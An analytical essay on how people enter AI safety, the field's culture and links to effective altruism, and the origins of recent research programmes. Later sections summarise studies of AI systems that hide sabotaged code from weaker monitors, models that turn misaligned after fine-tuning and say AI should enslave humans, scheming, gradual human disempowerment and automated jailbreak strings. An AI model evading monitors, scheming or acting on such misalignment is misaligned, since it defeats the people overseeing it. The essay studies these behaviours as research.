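David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, disputed this. In the EA Survey's larger samples, which included more than 500 people working at effective altruist organisations and more than 800 doing direct work on a cause, highly engaged effective altruists did tend to favour longtermist causes. Leaving out technical alignment researchers may also have lowered the support for longtermist causes that AE Studio found, since effective altruists who think AI is the most important problem are more likely to have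 gone to work on it.

The EA Survey can't measure the overlap either, because it covers only people already in the movement. But it does show how the ways people find the movement have changed. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. By 2024 that share was below 10%, and the most common sources were personal contacts (18%) and 80,000 Hours (16%). Among the most recent recruits, about a quarter had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours. Because 80,000 Hours now concentrates on AGI, some of the people it reaches may go into AI safety without joining the movement.

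### Fellowships

Newer routes into AI safety include courses from BlueDot and fellowships that pay people to do a few months of mentored research. MATS is one of the best-known fellowships. Full-time students at Stanford started it, and it now takes both students and people who already have careers.

A commenter on LessWrong once claimed that effective altruism clubs at universities had been the main way into alignment research in recent years. MATS staff replied that this didn't match their experience. Only about 20% of the participants in their previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those they accepted were working professionals. In their latest application round at the time, the most common sources of applicants were, in order:

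1. personal recommendations
2. posts on X
3. BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses
4. LessWrong
5. 80,000 Hours
6. AI safety student groups

Effective altruism groups and conferences are not on the list, which is good evidence that MATS did not depend mainly on them for applicants. It is weaker evidence about how applicants first became interested in AI safety. A student might attend an effective altruism group for two years, hear about MATS from a friend there and be counted under personal recommendations. MATS gave only the order of the sources, so the size of the gap between first and sixth place is unknown.

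A dataset of 647 former fellows gives some idea of how they moved between programmes. It covers only nine fellowships, but these include ones on technical research, policy and journalism. The table shows the five largest fellowships.

| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship first | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15% | 7% |
| GovAI, on the governance of AI | 118 | 13% | 10% |
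| ERA | 84 | 10% | 20% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 12% | 15% |
| Talos, on AI policy in Europe | 62 | 18% | 19% |
| All nine | 647 | 12% | 11% |

Almost four in five fellows had done only one fellowship, which suggests that the programmes mostly bring in new people rather than taking the same people repeatedly. MATS seems more often to be the last programme people do before getting a job, while more ERA fellows go on to further training. However, the dataset doesn't record earlier contact with student groups, conferences or career advisers, so a fellow who had run an effective altruism group for three years would look as new to the field as one with no earlier involvement.

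A rough check of the same profiles suggested that about 80% of the fellows stayed in AI safety. MATS reports the same figure for people who took part before 2025, and says that 10% founded AI safety organisations. Both retention figures are uncertain, because the person who classified the profiles relied partly on AI tools and had no formal definition of AI safety work, and MATS has reason to present its graduates' careers favourably. The fellowships also may not have caused these careers, since programmes that reject most applicants tend to choose people who were already determined to enter the field.

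### What employers look for

Employers influence how people enter the field by deciding whom to hire. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical work. They said the field had plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore wanted recruits who could already work independently and choose promising research questions.

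Employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from someone they trusted, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision time. Publications and academic references counted for less. This favours candidates who already know people in AI safety, including those who met them through effective altruism. It also makes fellowships valuable to people without contacts, since a mentor can watch them work for several months and then vouch for them. One suggestion was that mentors write standard evaluations, so that employers could give more weight to the records of candidates they don't know.

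Some jobs require experience that student groups and fellowships can't easily provide. AI companies often choose their own engineers to build safety methods into products, because the work requires years of experience with large software systems and knowledge of how the company operates. Governance organisations want people who have learned how government works by working in it. An engineer who moves to a safety team within the same company may enter AI safety without going through effective altruism or a fellowship.

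MATS describes its findings as impressions, and it interviewed relatively few people about governance. It also runs the kind of programme its interviewees said was important for hiring. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) reports a separate survey by 80,000 Hours of people who run organisations working on AGI. Several of them recommended the same few programmes as good ways to gain skills. MATS's account is therefore not the only evidence that employers value such programmes, though 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask and knows this network well.

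Experienced outsiders can still find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* collects accounts from 13 people who had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law and policy. They described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Organisations can often hire lawyers and finance staff from other fields, but they tend to look for people who already know AI safety to run programmes. An openly advertised job may draw hundreds of applicants, but a person with a friend in the field still has an advantage.

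### Separate routes with the same funder

People can now enter AI safety without joining effective altruism or knowing much about it. They can take a course, apply for a fellowship after seeing a post on X, join an AI safety group at university, or move to a safety team from another job in the same company. There is fairly good evidence that effective altruism has become one route among many, but no survey since 2023 shows what share of newcomers use each route.

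The routes are less independent financially, because Coefficient Giving funds effective altruist organisations as well as MATS and BlueDot. MATS also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and says it could not run its upcoming programmes without its donors. If Coefficient Giving cut its funding for recruitment, effective altruist groups, MATS and BlueDot could all shrink.

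Bergal's 60% therefore can't show whether people are moving away from effective altruism. If every respondent who named an effective altruism group had instead named MATS, the share naming something the funder supported would still be 60%, even though the movement's direct part in recruitment would have fallen sharply. To detect such a change, a new survey would need to record separately whether each influence taught effective altruist ideas, who ran it and who paid for it.

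The people who run a programme can also connect it to effective altruism, even when its participants have no connection to the movement. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, told Bergal that the most important influence on his path was his university's effective altruism group, where he learned about AI safety and gained experience running projects. Someone might now apply to MATS after seeing a post on X and never attend an effective altruist event, yet get part of her training from a programme that Kidd helped to expand.

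Counting everyone with an indirect link to effective altruism as the movement's recruit would overstate its role, because the link weakens with each step and other people also contributed. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 20 might enter through effective altruism groups, 50 through fellowships whose directors once belonged to such groups, and 30 from ordinary jobs in industry or government. The movement recruited the first 20 directly. It also helped bring in the next 50 indirectly, but how much it helped depends on whether someone else would have built similar fellowships. Anthropic pays for its own fellowship, which shows that an employer can run one without money from Coefficient Giving. However, its founders' ties to effective altruism make it a poor example of a route unconnected to the movement.

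## What observers and insiders report about the field's culture

People who join a field pick up habits from those already there, such as where to publish, whom to trust and which problems to take seriously. AI safety could therefore keep working much as effective altruists set it up, even if few of its staff have any tie to the movement. It could also keep its organisations but lose the reasoning that led people to found them. Some observers say the field is still a closed community, while some effective altruists fear that people in it are forgetting the original reasons for working on AI.

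### How a community produces its own knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, often met people worried about existential risk from AI while she was a graduate student at Berkeley. To her, they seemed like a tight cluster at the edge of academic events. In 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund was giving such people a lot of money, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton decided to study them. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, she recalled wondering whether the community would still exist a year later, but it grew.

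The resulting ethnography, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treats these people as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about how to do the most good. She takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading forum papers on how to make them safer. By then a single community has influenced her reading, her choice of career and her idea of good research.

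Ahmed said in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that people post research on web forums without peer review, and that others build on it at once because they all consider the problem urgent. A newcomer can get a response to an idea in days, but mostly from readers who share its assumptions.

Forecasts and prize competitions help spread the community's ideas. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive within ten years makes the danger feel pressing and gives journalists and officials a number to repeat. Ahmed also mentions organisations that poll the public on whether AI could kill everyone and pass the results to the media and policymakers. A prize sponsor chooses a question and pays people to work on it, so entrants engage with the sponsor's concerns whether or not they share its values. Grants can work the same way. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors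 to take time off teaching, and Ahmed found that they thought of it as just another grant. But a sponsor can also reward disagreement, as Open Philanthropy did in its essay contest.

Ahmed found most of her interviewees very earnest. Not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists, and she had met people who wore the movement's branded clothing but said they just liked the community. Many seemed to want somewhere to discuss their fears without ridicule. Most had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers, and they had read the same few books by Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord. Ahmed thinks the community is less interdisciplinary than it appears, and that its best-known members never have to discuss what the world would lose if they were wrong.

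These observations are good evidence that people can take up the community's habits without its philosophy. They are weaker evidence that AI safety is unusually closed, because the ethnography doesn't compare it in depth with other fields, many of which also have a standard reading list and a small social circle. Ahmed is also a critic of the field who considers many of its fears speculative. The ethnography appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power, for which contributors reviewed one another's papers. The editors wanted a supportive process because earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of power in computing. Their reason is understandable, but the process meant that people with similar concerns did some of the checking, which is also what Ahmed finds in AI safety forums.

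### What has changed since the fieldwork

Ahmed and her colleagues began their research before ChatGPT, when the community was much smaller. By 2024 she was pointing out that AI safety was no longer neglected. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, reports that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as half a dozen public bodies in Britain, North America, Australia and the European Union began to pay for research. It also reports that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. These totals depend on what the post counts as safety, but researchers funded by governments or investors have less need to please effective altruist donors.

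Recruiting has changed too. One reader of Transformer, an online publication about AI, called the publication's criticism of the field "a few years out of date". The reader said programmes used to recruit mainly among effective altruists and rationalists because most interested people belonged to those groups, but BlueDot now advertises its courses on LinkedIn. Another reader mentioned a £15 million grant programme at Britain's AI Security Institute that was meant to involve traditional academics and could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Nobody checked these comments before they were published, though the claim about recruiting fits what MATS reports about its applicants.

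### Friends, funders and peer review

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the article these readers were answering, concerns research more than recruiting. It mainly argues that AI safety researchers built their own system of training, funding and publishing outside universities, and so gave up some useful checks. They had reasons to leave, since universities could not afford the computing power that the most advanced models need, and until recently many academics dismissed fears of extinction as a fringe belief. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the academics' suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

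The article uses METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, to show how closely people are connected. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano later joined the American government's institute and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, and its founder and several of its researchers came from AI companies. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. Even so, it is harder to publish a damaging result about a company where your friends work, or to tell a funder that its favourite idea has failed. This criticism is more credible because Transformer published it even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

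David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities had given him several reasons for not publishing in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Researchers who talk only to their colleagues may not find out that someone elsewhere has already solved their problem. Some specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

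The same isolation could lead people to read too much into their results. A paper that Transformer quotes compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from its testers, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. The paper treats the danger as serious, but notes that most claims about "rogue" behaviour come from a small, overlapping set of researchers who all argue that very powerful AI may be near.

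The evidence that funders and friends decide what the field studies is weaker. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But according to the LessWrong post, grants for interpretability total only about $1 million, and the subject gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. Grantmakers alone therefore probably don't explain its popularity, though Anthropic can pay its own researchers without making grants. In the same week that Transformer published its article, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of this work, so the field's large employers can still change their priorities.

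*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports Keivan Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers. None of them cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations properly. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie classified the papers alone and had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning. New papers can rarely cite a replication because nobody has had time to attempt one. The pilot suggests that outside checks are uncommon in alignment research, but it can't show that they are less common than elsewhere.

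Secrecy at the companies comes instead from commercial pressure, and hiring fewer effective altruists would not remove it. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication and commented mostly on how the company would look. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

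### The case for publishing quickly

Many safety researchers would accept much of this description but defend their way of working. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. By then companies may have replaced the model the paper warns about.

Peer review in machine learning also has serious problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that a leading conference condemned the practice in its publication rules. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now post papers online before review. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time a conference presents them. Informal publication is therefore normal across the discipline and did not come from effective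 altruism alone. According to one Transformer reader, most MATS participants do publish at a main conference.

This is a good reason to work quickly but a poor reason to work in closed circles, because a researcher can post a result today and send it to a sceptic at another university the same afternoon. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for a new team, said that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Choosing acquaintances saves time, but it may exclude someone who would have noticed a mistake.

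The case for hurrying also depends on a forecast that outsiders might question. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explained that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. If that forecast is wrong, the field has given up careful review for little benefit. Researchers who skip outside review because they expect AGI soon should at least let outsiders examine the forecast.

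### What safety and ethics researchers say about each other's methods

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. It recruited participants mainly through a 2026 conference that researchers from both fields attend. Thirty-two of the 93 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophical questions. About 71% were in universities, so the sample provides little evidence about the non-profits that Transformer describes.

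The study examines what researchers think of collecting evidence from people, through interviews, surveys or experiments, and what stops them from doing it. In every discipline, respondents valued such research more than they practised it. They also rated how useful different methods would be for four risks, including the loss of human skills and human extinction. For a serious risk that already exists, social researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points above alternatives such as automated benchmarks, compared with 0.42 points for technical researchers. The study's estimates imply that for a serious future risk, such as extinction, these differences would fall to 0.41 and 0.09, leaving technical researchers with almost no preference.

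Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than social and governance researchers did, which fits the co-authorship data on safety and ethics. One technical interviewee thought AI safety people were probably prejudiced against traditional academia. Another interviewee felt safety dominated the conference because its groups had "money and presence".

Closed-mindedness is only part of the explanation. Some interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed. Companies may also update a model before a slow study of its users is finished. Respondents ranked lack of time and lack of money as the biggest obstacles. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 experiment after losing a grant.

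Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged research on people. One doctoral student described their supervisor as a standard computer scientist, interested in better benchmark scores and achieving AGI. A preference for technical methods can evidently come from computer science without any influence from effective altruism. Bo and colleagues grouped people by discipline rather than by ties to the movement, so their results can't separate the two influences. The interviews probably also give too favourable a picture of research on people, since volunteers were likely already interested in it.

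### The fear of forgetting why

Matt Reardon has almost the opposite complaint. Writing as Mjreard, in *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, he describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. He accepts that dropping the label can make it easier to find allies, but he worries that people will come to treat AI safety as the goal, when it was supposed to be a way of doing the most good. The term is so broad that someone could work on problems like petty scams or biased chatbots and still seem to be serving the cause. Reardon thinks such work does little for the long-run future. Someone who cares most about harm to people alive today might see the same change as an improvement.

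Reardon opens with a retreat run by a former effective altruist group that had taken a neutral name. He guessed that three or four of the roughly 25 attendees were vegetarian or vegan, where before 2023 he would have expected about 70%. When somebody gave a short talk on earning to give, he expected hard questions about which charities work best, but most people nodded politely, a few asked basic questions and a few were mildly offended. Reardon labels the story as fictionalised, so its numbers can't serve as data. Diet is also a doubtful measure of whether someone remembers why AI matters, though it may show how far a group has moved from effective altruist customs.

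Reardon writes that the most digestible summary of AI risks in BlueDot's curriculum covered discrimination, copyright, the exploitation of workers, privacy, reduced social connection and faulty self-driving cars before it reached what he calls "real risks". He had also met several people who finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. One reading and a few conversations don't show what the whole course teaches or what most students learn. MacAskill's example of AI-enabled coups shows that BlueDot's readings have also covered more than everyday harms. Reardon's complaint is better evidence about the course those students took than about what BlueDot teaches now.

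Reardon also worries about organisations that take up modest, respectable questions to gain credibility, which they plan to use later for work on existential risk. He compares them to politicians who keep compromising until they forget what they wanted power for. As a remedy, he wants people in AI safety to keep comparing the importance of their projects with that of factory farming and the deaths of children from disease. He suggests that someone who can't explain why their project matters more than those problems may have chosen the wrong one. Koehler's case for explicit moral reasoning leads to similar advice. Reardon doesn't think the field has reached a crisis, and he admits to caring more about the idea of effective altruism than about its impact.

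### Three ways to lose the original aim

A commenter on the essay described, with some deliberate caricature, three ways that pursuing influence could displace the aim of reducing existential risk.

An organisation may keep building influence until it is too late to use it, even though its staff still care about existential risk. There is always another official to build a relationship with, and nobody can be sure that superintelligent AI is only a couple of years away.

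People's values may also change gradually. The commenter borrowed a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly less opposed to murder. Each pill gives him less reason to refuse the next. Similarly, someone who spends years among policy specialists may come to believe that unemployment matters as much as extinction.

Hiring can change an organisation in this way without changing anyone's mind. If 20 people who all focus on existential risk hire ten colleagues a year, only three of whom share that focus, and four of the focused staff leave each year, the result would be:

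| | Focused on existential risk | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| After one year | 19 | 26 | 73% |
| After two years | 18 | 32 | 56% |
| After three years | 17 | 38 | 45% |

The organisation has lost only three focused people overall, but they are now a minority and could lose a vote on its priorities.

Finally, people may follow status without noticing. Among effective altruists, a person can win respect by being frugal, open-minded and serious about existential risk. In government or industry, the same wish for respect may lead someone to work on better products or whatever issue is in the news. The commenter guessed that this was the most common route but had no evidence for ranking the routes. This one is also the hardest to observe, because a person's stated beliefs may stay the same while their choices change.

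An outsider could look for signs of each of these. An organisation that is waiting too long will have growing access to officials but few proposals on catastrophic risk. If values are changing, staff should rank problems differently from year to year. If status is the cause, people who move from a movement organisation to a company or ministry should change what they work on more than those who stay.

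### Whether the two complaints conflict

The critics mostly describe different people. Transformer describes research groups in the Bay Area and London whose members often know one another, while Reardon describes local groups, introductory courses and organisations that seek influence over policy. A field of this size can include both close-knit researchers and newcomers who have never compared work on AI with work on malaria.

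A single organisation could have both faults. It might hire only friends of its staff, rarely publish for outsiders, and never ask whether its work is the best use of its money. Closed hiring helps staff stay loyal to one another, but it doesn't make them revisit their aims. Habits built into everyday practice, such as posting on forums and hiring on a trusted person's recommendation, seem most likely to survive a change of staff because newcomers pick them up by doing the job. The habit of comparing causes is easier to lose, since an employee can do good work for years without it.

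The two complaints conflict over whom to let in. Ahmed and Transformer would welcome more people with different assumptions, some of whom will not care much about existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and argues that a technical community warned about AI before it had built a broad coalition to turn public anxiety into political action. Reardon would worry about how such a coalition would change the field's aims. Organisations could reduce the conflict by being open about who may join and criticise them while stating plainly which harms they exist to prevent. Newcomers would then know what they were being asked to support and could argue against it.

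## Where recent research programmes came from

AI safety researchers have taken up several new research programmes since 2023, each a question and a way of studying it that several groups pursue. The origins of these programmes help show whether effective altruists supply ideas that others would not. Effective altruists contributed something distinctive if they began a programme when nobody else was close to the idea, but the field would probably have had the programme anyway if outsiders published much the same idea at about the same time.

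### The claim that effective altruists start more

In a comment on *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Eli Rose claims that effective altruists are "still person-for-person outperforming" in founding helpful new research agendas. He credits their moral focus, flexibility, ambition and concern for the truth in confusing subjects. He expects the advantage to last for some years and guesses that these traits will matter more as preparing for advanced AI becomes more complicated. Rose has funded both AI safety and effective altruist recruiting since 2020, so he has probably seen more programmes begin than most people, though as a grantmaker he mainly sees the ones whose founders ask for money.

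Besides listing 13 names, Caleb Parikh also said that people with the movement's values had done the vast majority of top-tier work, though he admitted that this was harder to justify. His example was Redwood Research, a non-profit where Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, both on his list, work. He noted that people on the list work on partly conflicting agendas, so he could not consider all of their work top-tier. He also allowed that effective altruism might have attracted such people early on but no longer be able to, in which case his list would be evidence about recruitment a decade ago.

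David T objected that Parikh and his colleagues had chosen which areas count as top-tier. A defence company that thinks winning an arms race is the safest course would list very different top contributors. David T also described how hiring could produce the pattern. People with a general interest in AI can find well-paid work without being asked about their views on alignment, which leaves the institutes that try to prevent an AI catastrophe with applicants who already share their aims.

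### What the claim needs

Rose's claim is about a rate, so it depends on how many effective altruists there are as well as on what they have started. Let *p* be their share of new programmes and *s* their share of staff. Then:

relative rate = (*p* / *s*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) / (1 − *s*))

A result of 1 means that effective altruists and everyone else start programmes equally often per head. The table is based on the assumption that effective altruists start 80% of programmes.

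| Their share of staff | Their share of programmes ÷ share of staff | The same ratio for everyone else | Relative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.67 | 0.29 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 2.00 | 0.4 |

The same record of success could therefore mean that effective altruists are nine times as productive as their colleagues or less than half as productive, and we can't work out which from a long list of impressive founders.

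The result also depends on who counts as staff. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, puts the number of people who refine models after their main training at more than 500 "in some sense", most of them at AI companies. McAleese counted only 600 technical staff in the whole field. Suppose that 200 of his 600 were effective altruists and that they started half of all programmes. Their relative rate would be 2. Adding 500 company engineers who were neither effective altruists nor founders would raise it to 4.5, although the number of programmes each group started would be unchanged. A fairer comparison would include only people whose jobs let them choose their own research questions.

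A handful of famous examples is also too few to show that effective altruists are more productive, even if the examples are chosen fairly. If effective altruists were half the staff and no more productive than anyone else, they would still start at least four of five programmes about 19% of the time. For at least 16 of 20 programmes, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

Nobody appears to have measured either share. McAleese's headcount doesn't record ties to effective altruism, and no complete list of programmes and their founders seems to exist.

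Arb Research's review is the closest thing to a list of programmes. It sorts technical work into more than 70 agendas and names some of the researchers and funders for many of them. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they describe the list as a set of things people happen to be doing. They estimate that between 5 and 50 people work on AI control, a range too wide for calculating output per head.

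The review also leaves out policy, indirect risks and the rights of AI systems, which are some of the areas where Koehler and MacAskill expect effective altruists to contribute most. Counting founders from it could therefore miss the movement's best work. Its entries need checking too. Someone whose work was covered commented on the LessWrong version, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, that three of their listed publications had working links but invented titles. A critique listed in the same entry did not seem to exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had written these details and that nobody had caught the mistakes.

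### Programmes that began close to the movement

AI control is probably the best example for Rose's side. Researchers in this area assume that a powerful model may be trying to sabotage the people who use it, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Redwood Research published the founding paper, *AI Control*, in December 2023. In its experiments, GPT-4 solved programming problems, sometimes under instructions to hide a deliberate flaw in the code. A weaker model that the researchers trusted looked for suspicious solutions, and people could inspect only a few. The researchers measured how often a flaw would get past these checks.

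Shlegeris, one of the paper's authors, had earlier helped choose grants for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Redwood. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute have since worked on control. Computer security specialists have long designed systems on the assumption that some insiders are hostile, and one of them might have applied that idea to language models before long. But Redwood did so while most alignment researchers were trying to make models trustworthy, and its experiment seems to have been the first of its kind.

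METR's time horizons have equally close ties to the movement but a more mixed ancestry. A time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks and recorded which tasks the models completed. They then fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as:

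chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If *β* were 1, its chance of success would reach 80% only on tasks of about 27 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

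The programme has documented ties to effective altruism among both its authors and its funders. Ben West, one of the two lead authors, used to help run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Another author, METR's founder Beth Barnes, is on Parikh's list. Open Philanthropy and the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors, have both funded this kind of evaluation.

*BRIDGE* (2026) traces the paper's idea to a 2023 proposal by Richard Ngo to compare AI systems with human experts who have a set amount of time for a task. Ngo worked at OpenAI but had designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course that BlueDot later ran, so his proposal came from a closely related community.

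A team led from Stanford University came close to the same measure in 2024. *Cybench*, a set of problems from hacking competitions, rated difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken. Without step-by-step guidance, models could solve only problems that had taken people up to 11 minutes. The team did not turn this into a single score or plot it over several years, the steps that made METR's work so widely known. The two teams might also have shared funders or advisers. Even so, METR was evidently not the only group that could have thought of using human time to rate tasks for AI.

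People inside and outside the movement then took up METR's measure. Toby Ord called it "novel and interesting" in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and suggested a simpler explanation of the results, in which a model has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task requires. If so, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50%. *BRIDGE* proposes using models' performance on a task to estimate how long it would take people, which would avoid the expense of timing people for every new test.

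METR's time horizon measure has become useful enough for statisticians to study in its own right. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

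### Ideas that several groups were close to

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a surprising result about training. They gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20% of the time on a chosen set of such questions, while the original model never did. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seemed to have learned something about its own character as well as a bad coding habit.

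Betley and Evans worked at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Evans had been at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom founded. One co-author worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, but others were at University College London and Warsaw University of Technology. Coefficient Giving has put more than $1 million into this line of work. Several groups followed it up within months, including one at OpenAI that looked for the internal features responsible. Arb Research calls it a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work".

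Less than two weeks before the paper appeared, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart had posted a related result. They trained models to mislead users on certain topics, and found that the models also produced more hate speech and stereotypes. Their main subject was deception as a form of attack, but they had seen a similar effect without being part of Betley's team. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had also shown in 2023 that further training could weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intended it to. Many people were running experiments of this kind by 2025, so someone else would probably have noticed the broader effect soon.

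Unlike the experimental programmes above, *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, makes a theoretical argument. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems can fill most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want. This would not require any AI system to plot against anyone. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, could ignore its citizens more safely, as some governments with large oil revenues already do.

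Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues doubt that telling obedient AI systems to protect people's interests would be enough, because companies and countries that kept people in charge might lose to competitors that did not. Influence in one area also affects the others, so companies that no longer need workers can still use their money to change laws. Their disagreement with those who think such instructions would be enough is largely about whether people would notice the problem and coordinate while they still had the power to act.

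The authors' affiliations don't clearly show where the idea came from. Kulveit ran a research group at Charles University in Prague and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. David Krueger was at the University of Montreal, David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto, and Nora Ammann at ARIA, a British government research agency. Universities or a government employed four of the six authors, although philanthropic grants can support a university group. Douglas is the Raymond D who worried that the movement's usual thinking would miss how AI changes cultures and institutions. If he is right, people can do this work and belong to the same network as effective altruists while disagreeing with many of them.

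Others had published parts of the argument before. In 2019 Paul Christiano described a future in which people slowly lose control because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people really want. In January 2024 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work on academic AI safety was funded mainly by Schmidt Sciences, distinguished a sudden AI catastrophe from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. She was more concerned with a collapse, while Kulveit and his colleagues were more concerned with a lasting loss of influence. Both reject the idea that an AI catastrophe must begin with one system seizing power.

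### Methods from other fields

AI safety researchers took the idea of a safety case from engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator states an overall claim, breaks it down into smaller claims and supports each one with tests or analysis. A regulator can then look for the weakest part of the argument instead of checking a standard list of precautions.

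In March 2024 Joshua Clymer, Krueger and two colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. A developer could argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For very capable systems, the developer might instead rely on the judgement of other AI systems that had proved credible. Britain's AI Security Institute and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI took up safety cases the same year. Safety cases were also on the programme of a workshop attended by more than 300 researchers in December 2025, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Adam Gleave's FAR.AI ran the workshop, and Gleave is also on Parikh's list.

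People close to the movement thus helped bring safety cases into discussions of catastrophic risk, but safety engineers had already begun to apply them to machine learning. In 2021 a group at the University of York published guidance on building a safety case for a system with a machine learning component, and later proposed its own approach for more general AI systems. AI companies and regulators could probably have learned the method from these engineers without any effective altruists, though they might have learned it later or used it mainly for self-driving cars and medical devices. The movement's likely contribution was to ask what a safety case would look like for a model that might deceive its testers.

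Effective altruism does even less to explain where research on robustness came from. In 2013 researchers at Google and several universities showed that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier mislabel it, and thousands of papers on attacks and defences followed. When chatbots became popular, some of the same researchers began studying them. In July 2023 a group from Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch's AI centre published a method for automatically finding strings of text that make chatbots answer harmful requests. Strings that worked on openly available models often worked on commercial ones too.

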